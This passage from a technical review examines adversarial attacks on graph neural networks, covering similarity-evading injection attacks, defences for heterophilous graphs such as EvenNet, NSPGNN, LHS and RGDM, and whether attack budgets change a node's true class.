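Here $\mathcal{L}(G')$ is the model's classification error on the attacked graph, $V_{\text{inj}}$ is the set of injected nodes, and β sets the weight given to similarity. At β = 0 this is an ordinary injection attack. A larger β more strongly penalises nodes whose features differ from their neighbours'.

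The researchers computed the attacks on a three-layer GCN, then applied them to other models that had already been trained. The table shows the accuracy of the most robust similarity-based defence, first without the penalty and then with it. PGD connects the injected nodes at random, TDGIA selects vulnerable targets, and ATDGIA is Chen and colleagues' variant of TDGIA. Computers is a network of products that customers buy together, and Arxiv is ogbn-arxiv.

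| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Computers | Arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 74.9 | 93.2 | 70.8 |
| PGD | 83.1 / 52.6 | 74.7 / 69.1 | 84.9 / 79.3 | 68.2 / 55.4 |
| TDGIA | 83.4 / 57.0 | 74.8 / 60.9 | 88.3 / 74.8 | 64.5 / 49.4 |
| ATDGIA | 83.1 / 42.2 | 74.7 / 61.1 | 86.0 / 80.9 | 67.0 / 45.6 |
| Network without edges | 61.8 | 65.6 | 84.1 | 52.5 |

Without the penalty, the attacks barely affected the best defence on Cora and Citeseer. With it, in 10 of the 12 cases, that defence performed worse than a neural network that ignores the edges. Much of the defence's apparent robustness therefore depended on the attacks not trying to keep neighbours' features similar.

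Averaged over all the models tested on Cora, the penalty lowered accuracy by only a further 2 to 6 points, compared with 26 to 41 points for the best similarity-based defence. It weakened the attack on an undefended GCN, because the attacker gave up some damage to keep neighbours' features similar. The penalised attacks were also less successful against the best models that combined adversarial training with layer normalisation, which rescales each node's representation. Those models kept at least 75% accuracy on Cora.

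An attack that preserves node-centred homophily can still reduce label agreement. In the five-paper example, the false citation between papers 3 and 5 raises paper 3's node-centred homophily from 0.87 to 0.98 but lowers the share of its neighbours in the same class from 0.67 to 0.50. A detector based on node-centred homophily would rate paper 3 as more similar to its neighbours than before, although the model now misclassifies it.

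### Starting from a copy of the target

*Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents QUGIA, an attack that keeps neighbours' features similar without a penalty term. QUGIA gives each injected node a copy of the target's features, then changes a fixed number of them. It connects the injected node to the target and some of the target's neighbours, which probably also resemble the copy if the graph is homophilous. It queries the victim model to find which feature changes do the most damage, so it needs no surrogate model.

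A near-copy of the target node can still do harm because similarity depends on all the features, while a classifier may rely heavily on a few. Suppose the target paper has 20 words, and the injected node has 18 of them plus three others that strongly indicate another class. The two nodes share 18 of 23 distinct words, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.78, compared with 0.15 for the genuine neighbour in the previous section's example.

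The next table gives results for an attack that adds 5% more nodes. Lower values mean more damage, and the values appear to be fractions of clean accuracy. The undefended values are averages over GCN, GAT and APPNP, and the defended ones are averages over GNNGuard and two similar models. AGIA is a gradient-based attack from Chen and colleagues.

| Attack | Cora, undefended | Cora, defended | Arxiv, undefended | Arxiv, defended |
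|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDGIA | 0.899 | 0.984 | 0.900 | 0.989 |
| TDGIA with penalty | 0.929 | 0.909 | 0.934 | 0.909 |
| AGIA | 0.920 | 0.981 | 0.881 | 0.990 |
| AGIA with penalty | 0.923 | 0.910 | 0.889 | 0.856 |
| QUGIA | 0.815 | 0.818 | 0.778 | 0.765 |

These results confirm that the penalty makes an attack less damaging to undefended models and more damaging to defended ones. QUGIA did about equally well on both, so the similarity-based defences gave almost no protection against it. Part of its lead may come from querying the victim model directly, while the other attacks relied on gradients from a surrogate with the same architecture.

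Liu and colleagues also compared the distributions of node-centred homophily on two graphs. QUGIA kept the distribution close to the original, although on one version of Citeseer it lowered the homophily of a few nodes from about 0.9 to about 0.7. All three defences in the test look for neighbours that are too dissimilar. A check for near-duplicates might work better against this attack, at least in graphs where genuine neighbours are rarely so similar.

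### When the genuine features are noisy

An attack can also leave the similarity distribution almost unchanged without trying to imitate anyone. *Devil's Hand* (He, Sun et al., 2025) studies locally private graph learning, in which users add random noise to their own data before sending it to a server. The server averages over neighbours to reduce the noise, then trains a GNN. The attacker registers fake users, links one to each target and submits the most extreme feature values that the privacy mechanism allows.

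When He and colleagues compared node-centred homophily before and after the attack on six graphs, they found no significant deviation, even though the fake users' features are meant to be as unlike the target's as possible and should therefore be easy to detect. They found the same for homophily measured between the two ends of each edge. The attack still reduced a GCN's accuracy on the target nodes from 84.2% to 66.1% on Cora and from 81.4% to 74.3% on Pubmed.

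He and colleagues attribute the result to the small scale of their changes. By default they targeted 9% of the nodes, with one false link each, so a distribution over the whole graph would not change much in any case. Noise may also have contributed. Under one of the privacy mechanisms they tested, a user reports either 1 or −1 for each selected feature. At the strongest privacy setting, the probability of reporting 1 is between 49.75% and 50.25%, whatever the true value. If the analysis used these reported features, genuine neighbours would have looked almost as unrelated as fake ones.

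He et al. gave the fake users random labels, so the attack would still reduce label homophily, h. Their default settings imply about 380 new edges on Cora, and only about one in seven of those would join nodes with the same label. This would lower h from 0.81 to roughly 0.77, a change that a check of feature similarity would not detect.

The evidence on detection is limited because the study compares charts of distributions and reports no detection rates. A detector might still find individual fake users even if the overall distribution is unchanged, although two other checks, one based on communities and one on clusters of features, also showed no clear anomalies.

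### Injecting real nodes

In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024) did not let the attacker choose features freely. They attacked five graph transformers, models that let every node receive information from every other node, not only from its neighbours. The models had to detect fake news from graphs showing how each news item spread through retweets. The attacker could add only real users from other graphs, with their features unchanged, and the result had to remain a valid retweet tree.

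In Chen and colleagues' analysis, ordinary injected nodes are so dissimilar to their neighbours because the attacker chooses their features freely, which is not possible here. The attacker can still pick unusual users, but each one is a plausible account. Label agreement does not help a defender either, because only the news items have class labels.

The attack was still effective under this restriction. Changing 2% of the edges halved the accuracy of some models. The retweet trees average 58 nodes in one dataset and 131 in the other, so 2% amounts to between one and three edges. Robustness varied a lot between models. SAN, a transformer, was surprisingly robust on both datasets, and a plain GCN was considerably more robust than some of the others.

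## Models meant to be robust on both kinds of graph

A defence that favours edges between similar nodes fails when an attacker adds such edges, and it discards useful edges when genuine neighbours are dissimilar. Several models try to avoid assuming that neighbours are similar. They use only neighbours an even number of steps away, compare nodes by their neighbourhoods, or learn a new graph. Most of the evidence for these models comes from non-adaptive attacks, so it probably overstates their robustness.

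### Even-hop neighbours

*EvenNet* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) starts from balance theory, the idea from social psychology often summed up as "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". If a graph has two balanced classes and each step along an edge leads to a node of the same class with probability h, then each step multiplies the class signal by λ = 2h − 1. A path of k steps therefore multiplies the signal by λᵏ and ends in the class where it began with probability (1 + λᵏ)/2.

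At h = 0.8, that probability is 0.80 after one step and 0.68 after two. At h = 0.2, it is 0.20 after one step and also 0.68 after two. A model that has learned to rely on direct neighbours in the first graph will be wrong on the second, but what it has learned about two-step neighbours will still hold.

The same argument works with more classes. If the other classes are evenly mixed, the probability of ending in the starting class after two steps exceeds the probability of ending in any other given class by λ². This difference cannot be negative, but it can be very small. With five classes, λ cannot fall below −0.25, so λ² is at most 0.0625 when the graph is heterophilous (λ < 0).

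Uneven mixing often makes two-step neighbours more useful. If seven classes form a circle and each node links only to the two adjacent classes, none of a node's direct neighbours share its class, but half of its two-step paths lead back to that class. In general, when classes are balanced and edges are undirected, the share of two-step paths from a class that return to it is the sum of the squares of the class shares among its neighbours, which is never below the chance level of 1/|Y|.

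EvenNet turns this into a GNN by removing every odd term from GPR-GNN:

$$Z=\sum_{k=0}^{\lfloor K/2\rfloor} w_k\,P^{2k}\,t(X),\qquad P=D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}.$$

Here t is an ordinary neural network applied to each node's features, K is the largest number of steps, and training sets the weights w_k. P has no self-loops. They would bring the direct neighbours back in, because (A + I)² = A² + 2A + I contains the term 2A.

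Discarding odd hops loses useful information. On a graph like Cora, with seven classes and h = 0.8, direct neighbours carry 0.77 of the class signal and two-step neighbours only 0.59. If a node's only neighbour has no other neighbours, the node's two-step paths all lead back to itself, so its edge adds no information. On eight clean real graphs, EvenNet was 0.3 to 2.1 points less accurate than GPR-GNN on seven and 0.3 points more accurate on the other.

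Lei and colleagues also analyse the filter in terms of frequency. A signal has low frequency if neighbours have similar values and high frequency if they have opposite ones. EvenNet treats the lowest and highest frequencies alike and suppresses those in between. Lei and colleagues prove that such a filter transfers better between homophilous and heterophilous graphs, but they assume that the highest frequency takes its largest possible value. In a connected graph, this happens only if the nodes split into two groups with no edges inside either, which is impossible if the graph contains even one triangle.

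### What EvenNet's experiments test

In the cleanest test, Lei and colleagues generated two-class graphs of 3,000 nodes, trained models on one graph and tested them on another, with no attack.

| Model | Train h = 0.92, test 0.92 | Train 0.92, test 0.08 | Train 0.08, test 0.08 | Train 0.08, test 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without edges | 57.9 | 57.2 | 56.9 | 59.2 |
| GCN | 75.2 | 60.3 | 60.5 | 77.9 |
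| GPR-GNN | 95.9 | 53.5 | 96.0 | 66.5 |
| EvenNet | 95.3 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 96.3 |

EvenNet's results match the theory's prediction. A version that keeps the odd terms but penalises them scored 93.9% in the second column, so a model doesn't have to drop them completely.

However, a structural attack rarely turns a homophilous graph into a heterophilous one. In the experiments described earlier, DICE with a budget of 20% lowered h on Cora only from 0.80 to 0.70. As long as λ stays positive, even-numbered hops have no advantage in sign, and their signal shrinks faster than that of direct neighbours. If an attack lowers λ from 0.6 to 0.4, direct neighbours lose a third of their signal and two-step neighbours lose more than half. A two-step path with one false edge and one genuine edge leads to the wrong class, because the false edge connects different classes and the genuine edge connects nodes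 of the same class.

Lei and colleagues tested poisoning at a budget of 20% with both Metattack and MinMax, a version of Topology attack that keeps retraining its surrogate. The attacks were not adaptive, because the surrogate was a two-layer GCN. ACM is a network of 3,025 papers in three classes, with h = 0.82.

| Model | Cora, Metattack | Citeseer, Metattack | ACM, Metattack | Cora, MinMax | Citeseer, MinMax | ACM, MinMax |
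|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 63.8 | 62.0 | 68.3 | 69.2 | 68.0 | 69.4 |
| GNNGuard | 76.0 | 68.6 | 62.2 | 73.2 | 66.1 | 66.2 |
| Pro-GNN | 75.3 | 68.2 | 84.0 | 77.9 | 72.3 | 73.5 |
| GPR-GNN | 76.3 | 69.6 | 88.8 | 77.2 | 72.8 | 88.2 |
| EvenNet | 77.7 | 71.0 | 89.8 | 78.4 | 73.5 | 89.8 |
| Network without edges | 58.6 | 62.9 | 85.7 | 59.8 | 63.7 | 85.7 |

EvenNet came first in every column, but GPR-GNN is the right comparison because it differs only in keeping the odd terms. EvenNet leads GPR-GNN by 0.7 to 1.6 points, about the size of the spread between runs.

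The EvenNet paper attributes the model's robustness to a smaller gap in homophily between training and test nodes. After Metattack on Cora, the gap was 0.28 for direct neighbours (0.42 against 0.70) and 0.13 for two-step neighbours. After MinMax, the gaps were 0.38 and 0.32. The λ² formula doesn't explain these reductions. Given the measured homophily of direct neighbours, it predicts two-step gaps of 0.27 and 0.36, which are only slightly smaller than the direct-neighbour gaps. A more likely cause is that Metattack repeatedly connects training nodes to the same few nodes, as other gradient-based attacks do on Cora. Two training nodes of the same class that share one of these neighbours become two-step neighbours, which raises two-step homophily.

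EvenNet's advantage was clearer under a form of DICE that rewired the test graph after training. DICE doesn't use a model to choose its changes, so this test was not adaptive either. On ACM, with changes amounting to 120% of the edges, EvenNet kept 88.7% accuracy and GPR-GNN 63.4%. A network that ignores the edges reaches about 86% there, so EvenNet still gained about three points from the heavily rewired graph.

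Under a non-adaptive MinMax attack, EvenNet's accuracy was 52.9% on Chameleon and 33.2% on Squirrel, compared with 48.8% and 30.3% for the network without edges. Lei and colleagues themselves describe Squirrel's edges as almost useless at this level. Both graphs also contain the duplicate nodes described in the first section.

They also tested the injection attacks that reward similarity, using Chen and colleagues' setup, in which the attacker has a GCN surrogate. On Citeseer, EvenNet kept 71% to 72% accuracy, against 56% to 58% for an efficient version of GNNGuard. That fits EvenNet's design, since it never compares features and so has no similarity test for the attack to evade. But on ogbn-arxiv, under the penalised PGD attack, GNNGuard reached 69% and EvenNet 59%.

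None of these experiments tests an adaptive attacker, who would optimise two-step paths directly, for instance by connecting a target to a gambit node whose neighbours all belong to one wrong class.

### Comparing neighbourhoods

Zhu, Ai and colleagues (2024) propose NSPGNN, a model that compares nodes by their neighbourhoods instead of their own features, in *Universally Robust Graph Neural Networks by Preserving Neighbor Similarity* (later versions have a different title).

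The theory behind it considers a linear surrogate that averages τ times and then applies one learned map. It relates the change in the attacker's loss during a training step to

$$-\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}\,\delta_i\delta_j^{\top},\qquad K=A^{\tau}X\,(A^{\tau}X)^{\top}.$$

K_ij measures how similar the aggregated neighbour features of nodes i and j are, and δ_i lists the prediction errors at node i, scaled by its degree. Zhu, Ai and colleagues conclude that an attacker prefers to connect pairs of nodes with a low K_ij. Because the formula does not contain h, they expect this to hold on both homophilous and heterophilous graphs.

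The formula doesn't establish that conclusion, because it describes how the loss changes when the weights take a training step on a fixed graph. An attacker needs to know how the loss changes when an edge is added or removed. The sign of each term also depends on the two nodes' errors. If a class-A node has errors of (−0.3, 0.3) and a class-B node has (0.3, −0.3), their dot product is −0.18, so a higher K_ij pushes the sum in the opposite direction from the way it would for two nodes of the same class.

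The theory agrees with Zhu and colleagues' account on homophilous graphs, because nodes of different classes have different neighbourhoods there, but the two can contradict each other on heterophilous graphs. In the earlier example of two classes that link only to each other, with ten neighbours per node, two class-A nodes have only class-B neighbours, so their aggregated features are identical. Under Zhu, Ai and colleagues' rule, an attacker should therefore leave them unconnected. But an edge between them is the harmful one, as the degree-based account correctly predicts.

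Zhu, Ai and colleagues' empirical evidence comes from Chameleon. After Metattack and MinMax, raw features could not distinguish false edges from genuine ones, but features aggregated over one or two steps were much less similar across false edges. After five or ten rounds of averaging, the difference disappeared because nearly all nodes had become alike. The difference after one or two steps is useful for detection, but it doesn't show that attackers seek out dissimilar neighbourhoods. Linked Wikipedia articles often share neighbours, which makes their aggregated features similar, so randomly added edges would probably also join nodes whose aggregated features are less similar.

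They also report that attacks raised h on Squirrel. The reversal in Zhu and colleagues' Theorem 2 doesn't explain this, because it requires λ below zero and Squirrel's λ is about 0.02. Mistakes by the surrogate are a possible cause, as they were for the same-class edges that Nettack added to FB100.

### How NSPGNN uses the comparison

NSPGNN computes the aggregated features AX and A²X and builds two new graphs from each. In a positive graph, every node links to the k nodes whose aggregated features are most similar to its own by cosine similarity. In a negative graph, it links to the k least similar. Features then travel along these graphs instead of the original edges:

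$$H^{(l)}=\sigma\!\left(H^{(l-1)}W_s+\hat A^{p}H^{(l-1)}W_o+(I-\hat A^{n})H^{(l-1)}W_d\right).$$

Âᵖ combines the two positive graphs and Âⁿ the two negative ones, with weights learned for each node. The first term is the ego-embedding with its own weights. The second is a smoothing, or low-pass, filter that averages a node with its positive neighbours. The third is a sharpening, or high-pass, filter that averages the node with its negative neighbours and subtracts the result from the node's own value. If a node has the value 0.6, one positive neighbour at 0.8 and one negative neighbour at 0.1, smoothing gives 0.7 and sharpening gives 0.6 − 0.35 = 0.25. The sharpened value measures how far the node is from nodes that are probably in other classes.

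Unlike raw features, aggregated features change when an attacker edits edges. In the five-paper example from the first section, the aggregated features of papers 3 and 5 have a similarity of 0.65 before the attack. The false citation between them adds each paper to the other's neighbourhood and raises the similarity to 0.93, the same as between papers 3 and 2, which share a class. An edited edge changes a node's aggregated features less when the node has many neighbours, so low-degree nodes are probably the most vulnerable.

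The next table gives accuracy on the clean graph and then under MinMax with a 25% budget. Crocodile is another network of Wikipedia articles, and GARNET is a defence that learns a simplified graph without assuming homophily. The attacks were standard ones, not adapted to NSPGNN.

| Model | Chameleon | Squirrel | Crocodile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPR-GNN | 71.0 / 38.4 | 51.3 / 30.5 | 63.2 / 46.0 |
| H2GCN | 61.7 / 41.4 | 34.4 / 28.9 | 54.7 / 42.7 |
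| GARNET | 67.7 / 47.8 | 47.8 / 33.2 | 68.5 / 60.8 |
| NSPGNN, positive graphs only | 72.9 / 51.6 | 59.9 / 39.6 | 71.9 / 59.1 |
| NSPGNN | 73.8 / 53.1 | 62.2 / 41.5 | 72.0 / 59.4 |

NSPGNN had the highest accuracy under attack on Chameleon and Squirrel, but its accuracy before the attack was also higher. On Squirrel, it lost 21 points, as many as GPR-GNN. On Chameleon, it lost 21 points and GARNET lost 20. On Crocodile, it lost 13 and GARNET lost 8. Most of its lead over GARNET therefore comes from its higher clean accuracy. Most of the benefit comes from the positive graphs.

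The duplicate nodes in Chameleon and Squirrel may explain part of NSPGNN's clean accuracy. Two nodes with the same neighbours have identical aggregated features, so a positive graph will tend to link them, and duplicates share a label. Changing one or two of a duplicate's 15 edges would hardly affect how closely the two nodes match, so this label leak could make NSPGNN look robust as well as accurate. A test on the filtered graphs would settle this. Cora, Citeseer and Photo, a homophilous network of products, don't have this problem, and charts for them show NSPGNN ahead of the other defences under the same non-adaptive attacks.

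### Looking for a hidden homophilous graph

A model can infer a graph that links similar nodes, instead of choosing which existing neighbours to rely on. Qiu, Nan and colleagues (2023) propose such a method, LHS (latent homophilic structures), in *Refining Latent Homophilic Structures over Heterophilic Graphs for Robust Graph Convolution Networks*.

Qiu and colleagues first compute the share of each node's neighbours that belong to other classes in Squirrel, and compare the distribution in the training set with that in attacked samples. The attacks shifted the distribution towards more heterophily, and larger shifts went with larger losses of accuracy. On Cora the shift was very small, so they argue that a more homophilous graph would be harder to disturb. This is hard to reconcile with the gap of 0.28 that Lei and colleagues measured on Cora after Metattack, where the training nodes had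 become the more heterophilous group.

LHS first tries to write each node's features as a weighted combination of other nodes' features:

$$\min_Q\ \lVert X-QX\rVert_F^2+\lambda_1\lVert Q\rVert_F^2,\qquad \operatorname{diag}(Q)=0,$$

where λ₁ is a penalty weight unrelated to homophily. The zero diagonal prevents a node from simply copying itself. If classes occupy different regions of the feature space, a node will draw mainly on members of its own class, and large entries in Q will mark pairs that belong together. LHS makes Q symmetric, keeps only its strongest patterns, removes negative values and rescales the result to weights between 0 and 1.

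It then refines this graph by contrastive learning. It makes two damaged copies by deleting some edges and hiding some features, and trains a GCN so that a node's representations in the two copies agree with each other but differ from those of other nodes. Labelled training nodes add a further constraint that pulls members of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. The new representations go back into the first step, and the experiments use two rounds. Finally, LHS mixes the learned graph with the original,

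$$S \leftarrow \zeta A+(1-\zeta)S,$$

with a smaller ζ for more heterophilous graphs. In one example from Squirrel, a node's local homophily rose from 25% to 55%.

LHS still relies on similarity, but between the features of nodes in the same class instead of between neighbours. This protects it from structural attacks to the extent that ζ is small, because the attacker cannot change the features X. Relying on features also means that LHS, like a network without edges, depends heavily on how informative they are. *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* describes a related method by Xie and colleagues, which uses a high-pass filter to learn a robust graph before refining it.

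Qiu and colleagues report that LHS lost little accuracy under a standard poisoning attack with budgets up to 25%, and that it was up to 20 points more accurate than Pro-GNN. They also tested two attacks that take place after training. The first replaces the test graph with a graph whose distribution is very different, and the second joins nodes of different classes with probability 0.9. None of the three attacks was adaptive. The results on Squirrel are odd. Other models for heterophilous graphs include UGCN, BM-GCN and GPNN.

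| Model | Clean | Shifted distribution | Injected cross-class edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| H2GCN | 37.9 | 48.3 | 36.3 |
| UGCN | 34.4 | 52.5 | 41.8 |
| BM-GCN | 51.4 | 57.3 | 59.8 |
| GPNN | 59.1 | 50.2 | 40.6 |
| LHS | 60.3 | 68.8 | 62.1 |

On Squirrel, LHS, UGCN and BM-GCN were all more accurate under both attacks than without one. Either the clean and attacked figures come from different setups, or the attacks made the task easier. The attacks could have done so because linking nearly all pairs from different classes creates a regular pattern that reveals the classes. In either case, these figures are weak evidence of robustness on Squirrel. On Chameleon, LHS's accuracy fell, as expected, from 72.3% without an attack to 67.3% and 60.1% under the two attacks.

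### Adding synthetic nodes

*RGDM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves the attacked edges in place and adds new labelled nodes to the graph. Its robust graph diffusion model generates these nodes in three stages.

An autoencoder first compresses each node's features and neighbourhood into a short list of numbers (a latent representation) and learns to reconstruct the originals from it. At the same time, it learns a mask that switches off unreliable edges. The attacker's changes tend to appear in the weaker patterns in the latent representations, so a penalty on all but the strongest patterns makes the autoencoder less likely to encode those changes.

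A diffusion model then learns to turn random noise into latent representations of a requested class. A decoder converts each representation into a node with features and edges. To avoid checking every possible neighbour, the decoder divides the graph into clusters, predicts which clusters the new node connects to, and picks neighbours only within those clusters. The new nodes connect to existing nodes but not to one another, and any classifier can train on the enlarged graph.

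Some of the effect comes from diluting the false edges. On Citeseer, adding 785 synthetic edges reduces the false share from 25% of the original number of edges to 20.6% of the new number. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this removes no false edges. They also state the limits of their theorem, which bounds the error of a linear classifier on fixed latent representations with a random training split. The theorem doesn't assume homophily, but it doesn't cover the generator, an adaptive attack or the final GNN.

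For heterophilous graphs, they added RGDM's nodes to LHS and ran standard, non-adaptive Metattack.

| Graph | Model | Clean | 15% budget | 25% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | LHS | 72.31 | 71.87 | 70.03 |
| Chameleon | LHS with RGDM | 74.02 | 72.98 | 72.41 |
| Actor | LHS | 38.87 | 36.79 | 35.37 |
| Actor | LHS with RGDM | 41.80 | 39.01 | 37.90 |

At the 25% budget, the gains were 2.38 points on Chameleon and 2.53 on Actor. On Actor, the gain was larger without an attack (2.93 points), which suggests that extra labelled nodes help in general. The clean LHS figures match those in Qiu and colleagues' paper to two decimal places. If Wang and colleagues copied them instead of rerunning LHS, differences in setup could account for some of the gain. Actor is also a poor test of whether a model uses edges robustly. A neural network that ignores edges reached 41.3% on Actor in Lei and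 colleagues' experiments and about 35% in another study, so the edges may contribute nothing.

Wang and colleagues did run an adaptive attack, but on other graphs and with a different classifier, the defence SG-GSR. Their attacker knows the generator, the mask and the classifier, and can change edges in the final graph, including those of synthetic nodes. It can make as many changes as 25% Metattack makes to the original graph. A stronger version also computes gradients through the edge mask. The table gives accuracy with RGDM, followed by the accuracy of SG-GSR alone in brackets.

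| Graph | Standard Metattack | Adaptive | Adaptive, through the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 79.1 (77.8) | 77.8 (74.8) | 76.9 (74.5) |
| Citeseer | 75.3 (72.7) | 73.4 (69.5) | 72.4 (69.2) |
| Polblogs | 88.8 (87.8) | 87.6 (84.7) | 86.6 (84.4) |
| Pubmed | 88.6 (87.2) | 87.2 (84.9) | 86.3 (84.6) |

RGDM loses only 2 to 3 points under the stronger attack and still outperforms SG-GSR. This is better evidence of robustness than there is for the other models here, but it comes from one family of attacks, and none of these graphs is heterophilous. The missing test is to adapt Metattack to LHS with RGDM and run it on a graph whose homophily is well below the chance level.

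### Specialised branches with certificates

*Adaptive Branch Specialization in Spectral-Spatial Graph Neural Networks for Certified Robustness* (Choi, Choi and Kim, 2025) presents SpecSphere, a model with two branches. The spectral branch specialises in homophilous neighbourhoods and trains against changed edges. It applies a polynomial filter over several steps, with a penalty that favours smooth signals. The spatial branch specialises in heterophilous neighbourhoods and trains against changed features. It uses attention between neighbours, or a mixture of smoothing and sharpening, with a reward for keeping neighbours' representations distinct.

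A gate then combines the two outputs for each node:

$$Z=\alpha\odot Z_{\text{spec}}+(1-\alpha)\odot Z_{\text{spat}}.$$

The values in α lie between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so the gate can weight the branches differently in different parts of a representation. Its inputs are both branches' outputs and a gradient-based estimate of how sensitive each branch is to changes in edges and features.

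The attacks used in training are adaptive because each follows the gradients of the branch it targets. By default, every tenth round adds an attack that changes edges and features together and targets the combined model. This joint attack is important for heterophilous graphs, where the gate should favour the spatial branch. That branch's own training attack does not change edges, so protection against structural attacks has to come largely from the joint rounds.

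SpecSphere's certificates work differently from randomized smoothing. Choi and colleagues bound how far each branch's output can move for a given change in its input, carry those bounds through the gate, and compare the result with the node's margin. If each edge change can lower a margin of 1 by at most 0.3, for example, three changes cannot flip the prediction. The guarantee also covers adaptive attacks within the certified size. The bound must account for the gate because an attack that changes the graph can also change which branch the gate weights more heavily.

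Choi and colleagues claim tighter certificates than earlier methods provide, covering both edge and feature changes on homophilous and heterophilous graphs. In their comparison of models, they also list EvenNet as having a certificate against feature changes. However, the theorems in Lei and colleagues' EvenNet paper compare how well filters transfer between graphs and do not guarantee any individual prediction.

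## When new edges change a node's true class

The experiments so far count an attack as successful if it changes a correct prediction. This assumes that the original prediction would still be correct after the attack. The assumption comes from image classification, where an attacker changes the model's answer by altering a picture so slightly that anyone can see it still shows the same thing. It is much harder to check whether a node that has gained ten neighbours still belongs to the same class. If a node's class depends partly on its neighbours, new ones may change it.

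### How much a budget allows

Most researchers limit an attack only by the number of edges it may change. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, still defines an attack as a search within a budget for the graph that most increases the loss. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) describes structural poisoning in similar terms.

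A node with four neighbours of its own class and one of another has a local homophily of 0.8. A budget equal to the node's degree, as in Zhu and colleagues' targeted experiments, allows five new edges. If all five lead to nodes of other classes, local homophily falls to 0.4. In a graph with two classes, six of the node's ten neighbours then belong to the other class.

A budget set for a whole graph can allow far more changes at a single node. In their paper on adversarial training, Gosch and colleagues point out that 5% of the edges in Cora-ML, another citation network, comes to 798 changes, while the average node has 5.68 neighbours. The 798 seems to count each edge twice, but even half of it is 70 times the average degree.

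Nettack's test of the degree distribution doesn't ensure that nodes keep their true classes either, as Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) show in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*. Suppose an attacker replaces an edge i–j within class A and an edge u–v within class B with the edges i–v and u–j. Every node keeps its degree, but both edges now join different classes. Repeating the swap can make a homophilous graph heterophilous without changing the degree distribution.

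*AHSG* (2024) also concludes that neither budgets nor constraints on graph properties preserve a graph's meaning. It instead limits the change in a GNN's hidden representations, but this way of testing whether the meaning has changed depends on a trained model.

### A graph model with a known best answer

Gosch, Sturm and colleagues needed graphs for which they could calculate the right answer, so they used the contextual stochastic block model, which they credit to *Contextual Stochastic Block Models* (2018). Like the block model in Wang and colleagues' experiments, it first gives each node a class, then draws edges and normally distributed features based on the classes. This version has two equally likely classes and connects a pair of nodes with probability p if they share a class and q if they don't. *Optimal Inference in Contextual Stochastic Block Models* (2023) notes that the model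 extends easily to classes of unequal size.

Since the probabilities are known, so is the best possible classifier. This is the Bayes classifier, which picks the more probable class given the features, the edges and the known labels. For a new node whose neighbours all have known labels, the log-odds of class A (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of class B) are approximately

$$\text{evidence from features} + \log\frac{p}{q}\times(\text{A-neighbours}-\text{B-neighbours}).$$

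Suppose an edge is four times as likely between two nodes of the same class as between two nodes of different classes. Each neighbour then shifts the log-odds of a node's class by log 4, or 1.39. If a class-A node's features contribute 1.0 and its only neighbour is also in class A, its log-odds favour A by 2.39. Adding edges to two class-B nodes subtracts 2.77, which makes B the more likely class.

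| Neighbourhood | Log-odds of A | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| One A-neighbour | 2.39 | 92% |
| One unlike edge added | 1.00 | 73% |
| Two unlike edges added | −0.39 | 40% |

The formula leaves out absent edges, which are also evidence, though weak. With the values of p and q that Gosch and colleagues used, each absent edge shifts the log-odds by less than 0.005, and the shifts nearly cancel when the classes are about equal in size.

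With the same features, the earlier node with four like neighbours and one unlike neighbour starts at 1.0 + 3 × 1.39 = 5.16. Adding four unlike edges is enough to reverse its best answer, so a budget of five is too large.

Gosch and colleagues prove that, when p is larger than q, the quickest way to change the Bayes classifier's answer is to add edges between classes or remove edges within the class, and that both work equally well. Theorem 1 shows that the same changes harm a GNN on a homophilous graph. A fall in homophily around a target therefore doesn't show whether the model made a mistake or the best answer changed.

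The two classifiers weigh a false edge differently, though. In this model, the Bayes classifier uses each neighbour's label and so gives all neighbours equal weight, whatever their features or degree. A GNN has only the neighbours' features, and its weighting may also depend on degree. A well-chosen edge can therefore make a GNN misclassify a node before it changes the Bayes classifier's prediction.

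### How often common budgets change the answer

Gosch and colleagues generated graphs of 1,000 nodes, connecting pairs in the same class with probability p = 0.63% and pairs in different classes with probability q = 0.15%, which gives the average node about as many same-class and different-class neighbours as in Cora. They varied K, the distance between the class means in standard deviations of the features. They then connected each test node to nodes of the other class and checked whether the Bayes classifier's prediction changed.

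The last four columns show the percentage of test nodes for which the best answer changed. The largest budget, degree plus two, is similar to the one in Zügner and colleagues' Nettack experiments.

| K | Bayes accuracy, features only | Bayes accuracy, with edges | One edge | Two edges | Degree | Degree + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.8 | 89.7 | 14.3 | 35.9 | 75.7 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 68.4 | 91.7 | 9.1 | 25.7 | 55.4 | 99.4 |
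| 2.0 | 83.4 | 94.7 | 4.4 | 14.1 | 39.6 | 80.5 |
| 3.0 | 92.6 | 97.4 | 1.9 | 6.2 | 21.9 | 51.7 |
| 5.0 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 9.1 |

The formula explains the jump between the last two columns. If all of a node's neighbours share its class, adding an equal number of unlike edges exactly cancels their evidence, leaving only the features as evidence of the node's class. Two more unlike edges subtract another 2.9 from the log-odds, and at K = 1 the features are rarely strong enough to offset that.

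When edges carry useful information, a model that keeps the same prediction under every attack within the larger budgets must therefore often be wrong, as judged by the Bayes classifier.

### Robustness beyond the right answer

Gosch and colleagues call a changed graph adversarial only if the model's original prediction was correct and the change alters that prediction but not the reference classifier's. If the change alters the reference classifier's prediction but not the model's, the model is over-robust. In the worked example, a model that switches to class B after one false edge has made an error, while a model that still predicts A after two is over-robust. A classifier that assigns every node the same class has no adversarial examples, but it is over-robust wherever an attack changes the correct class.

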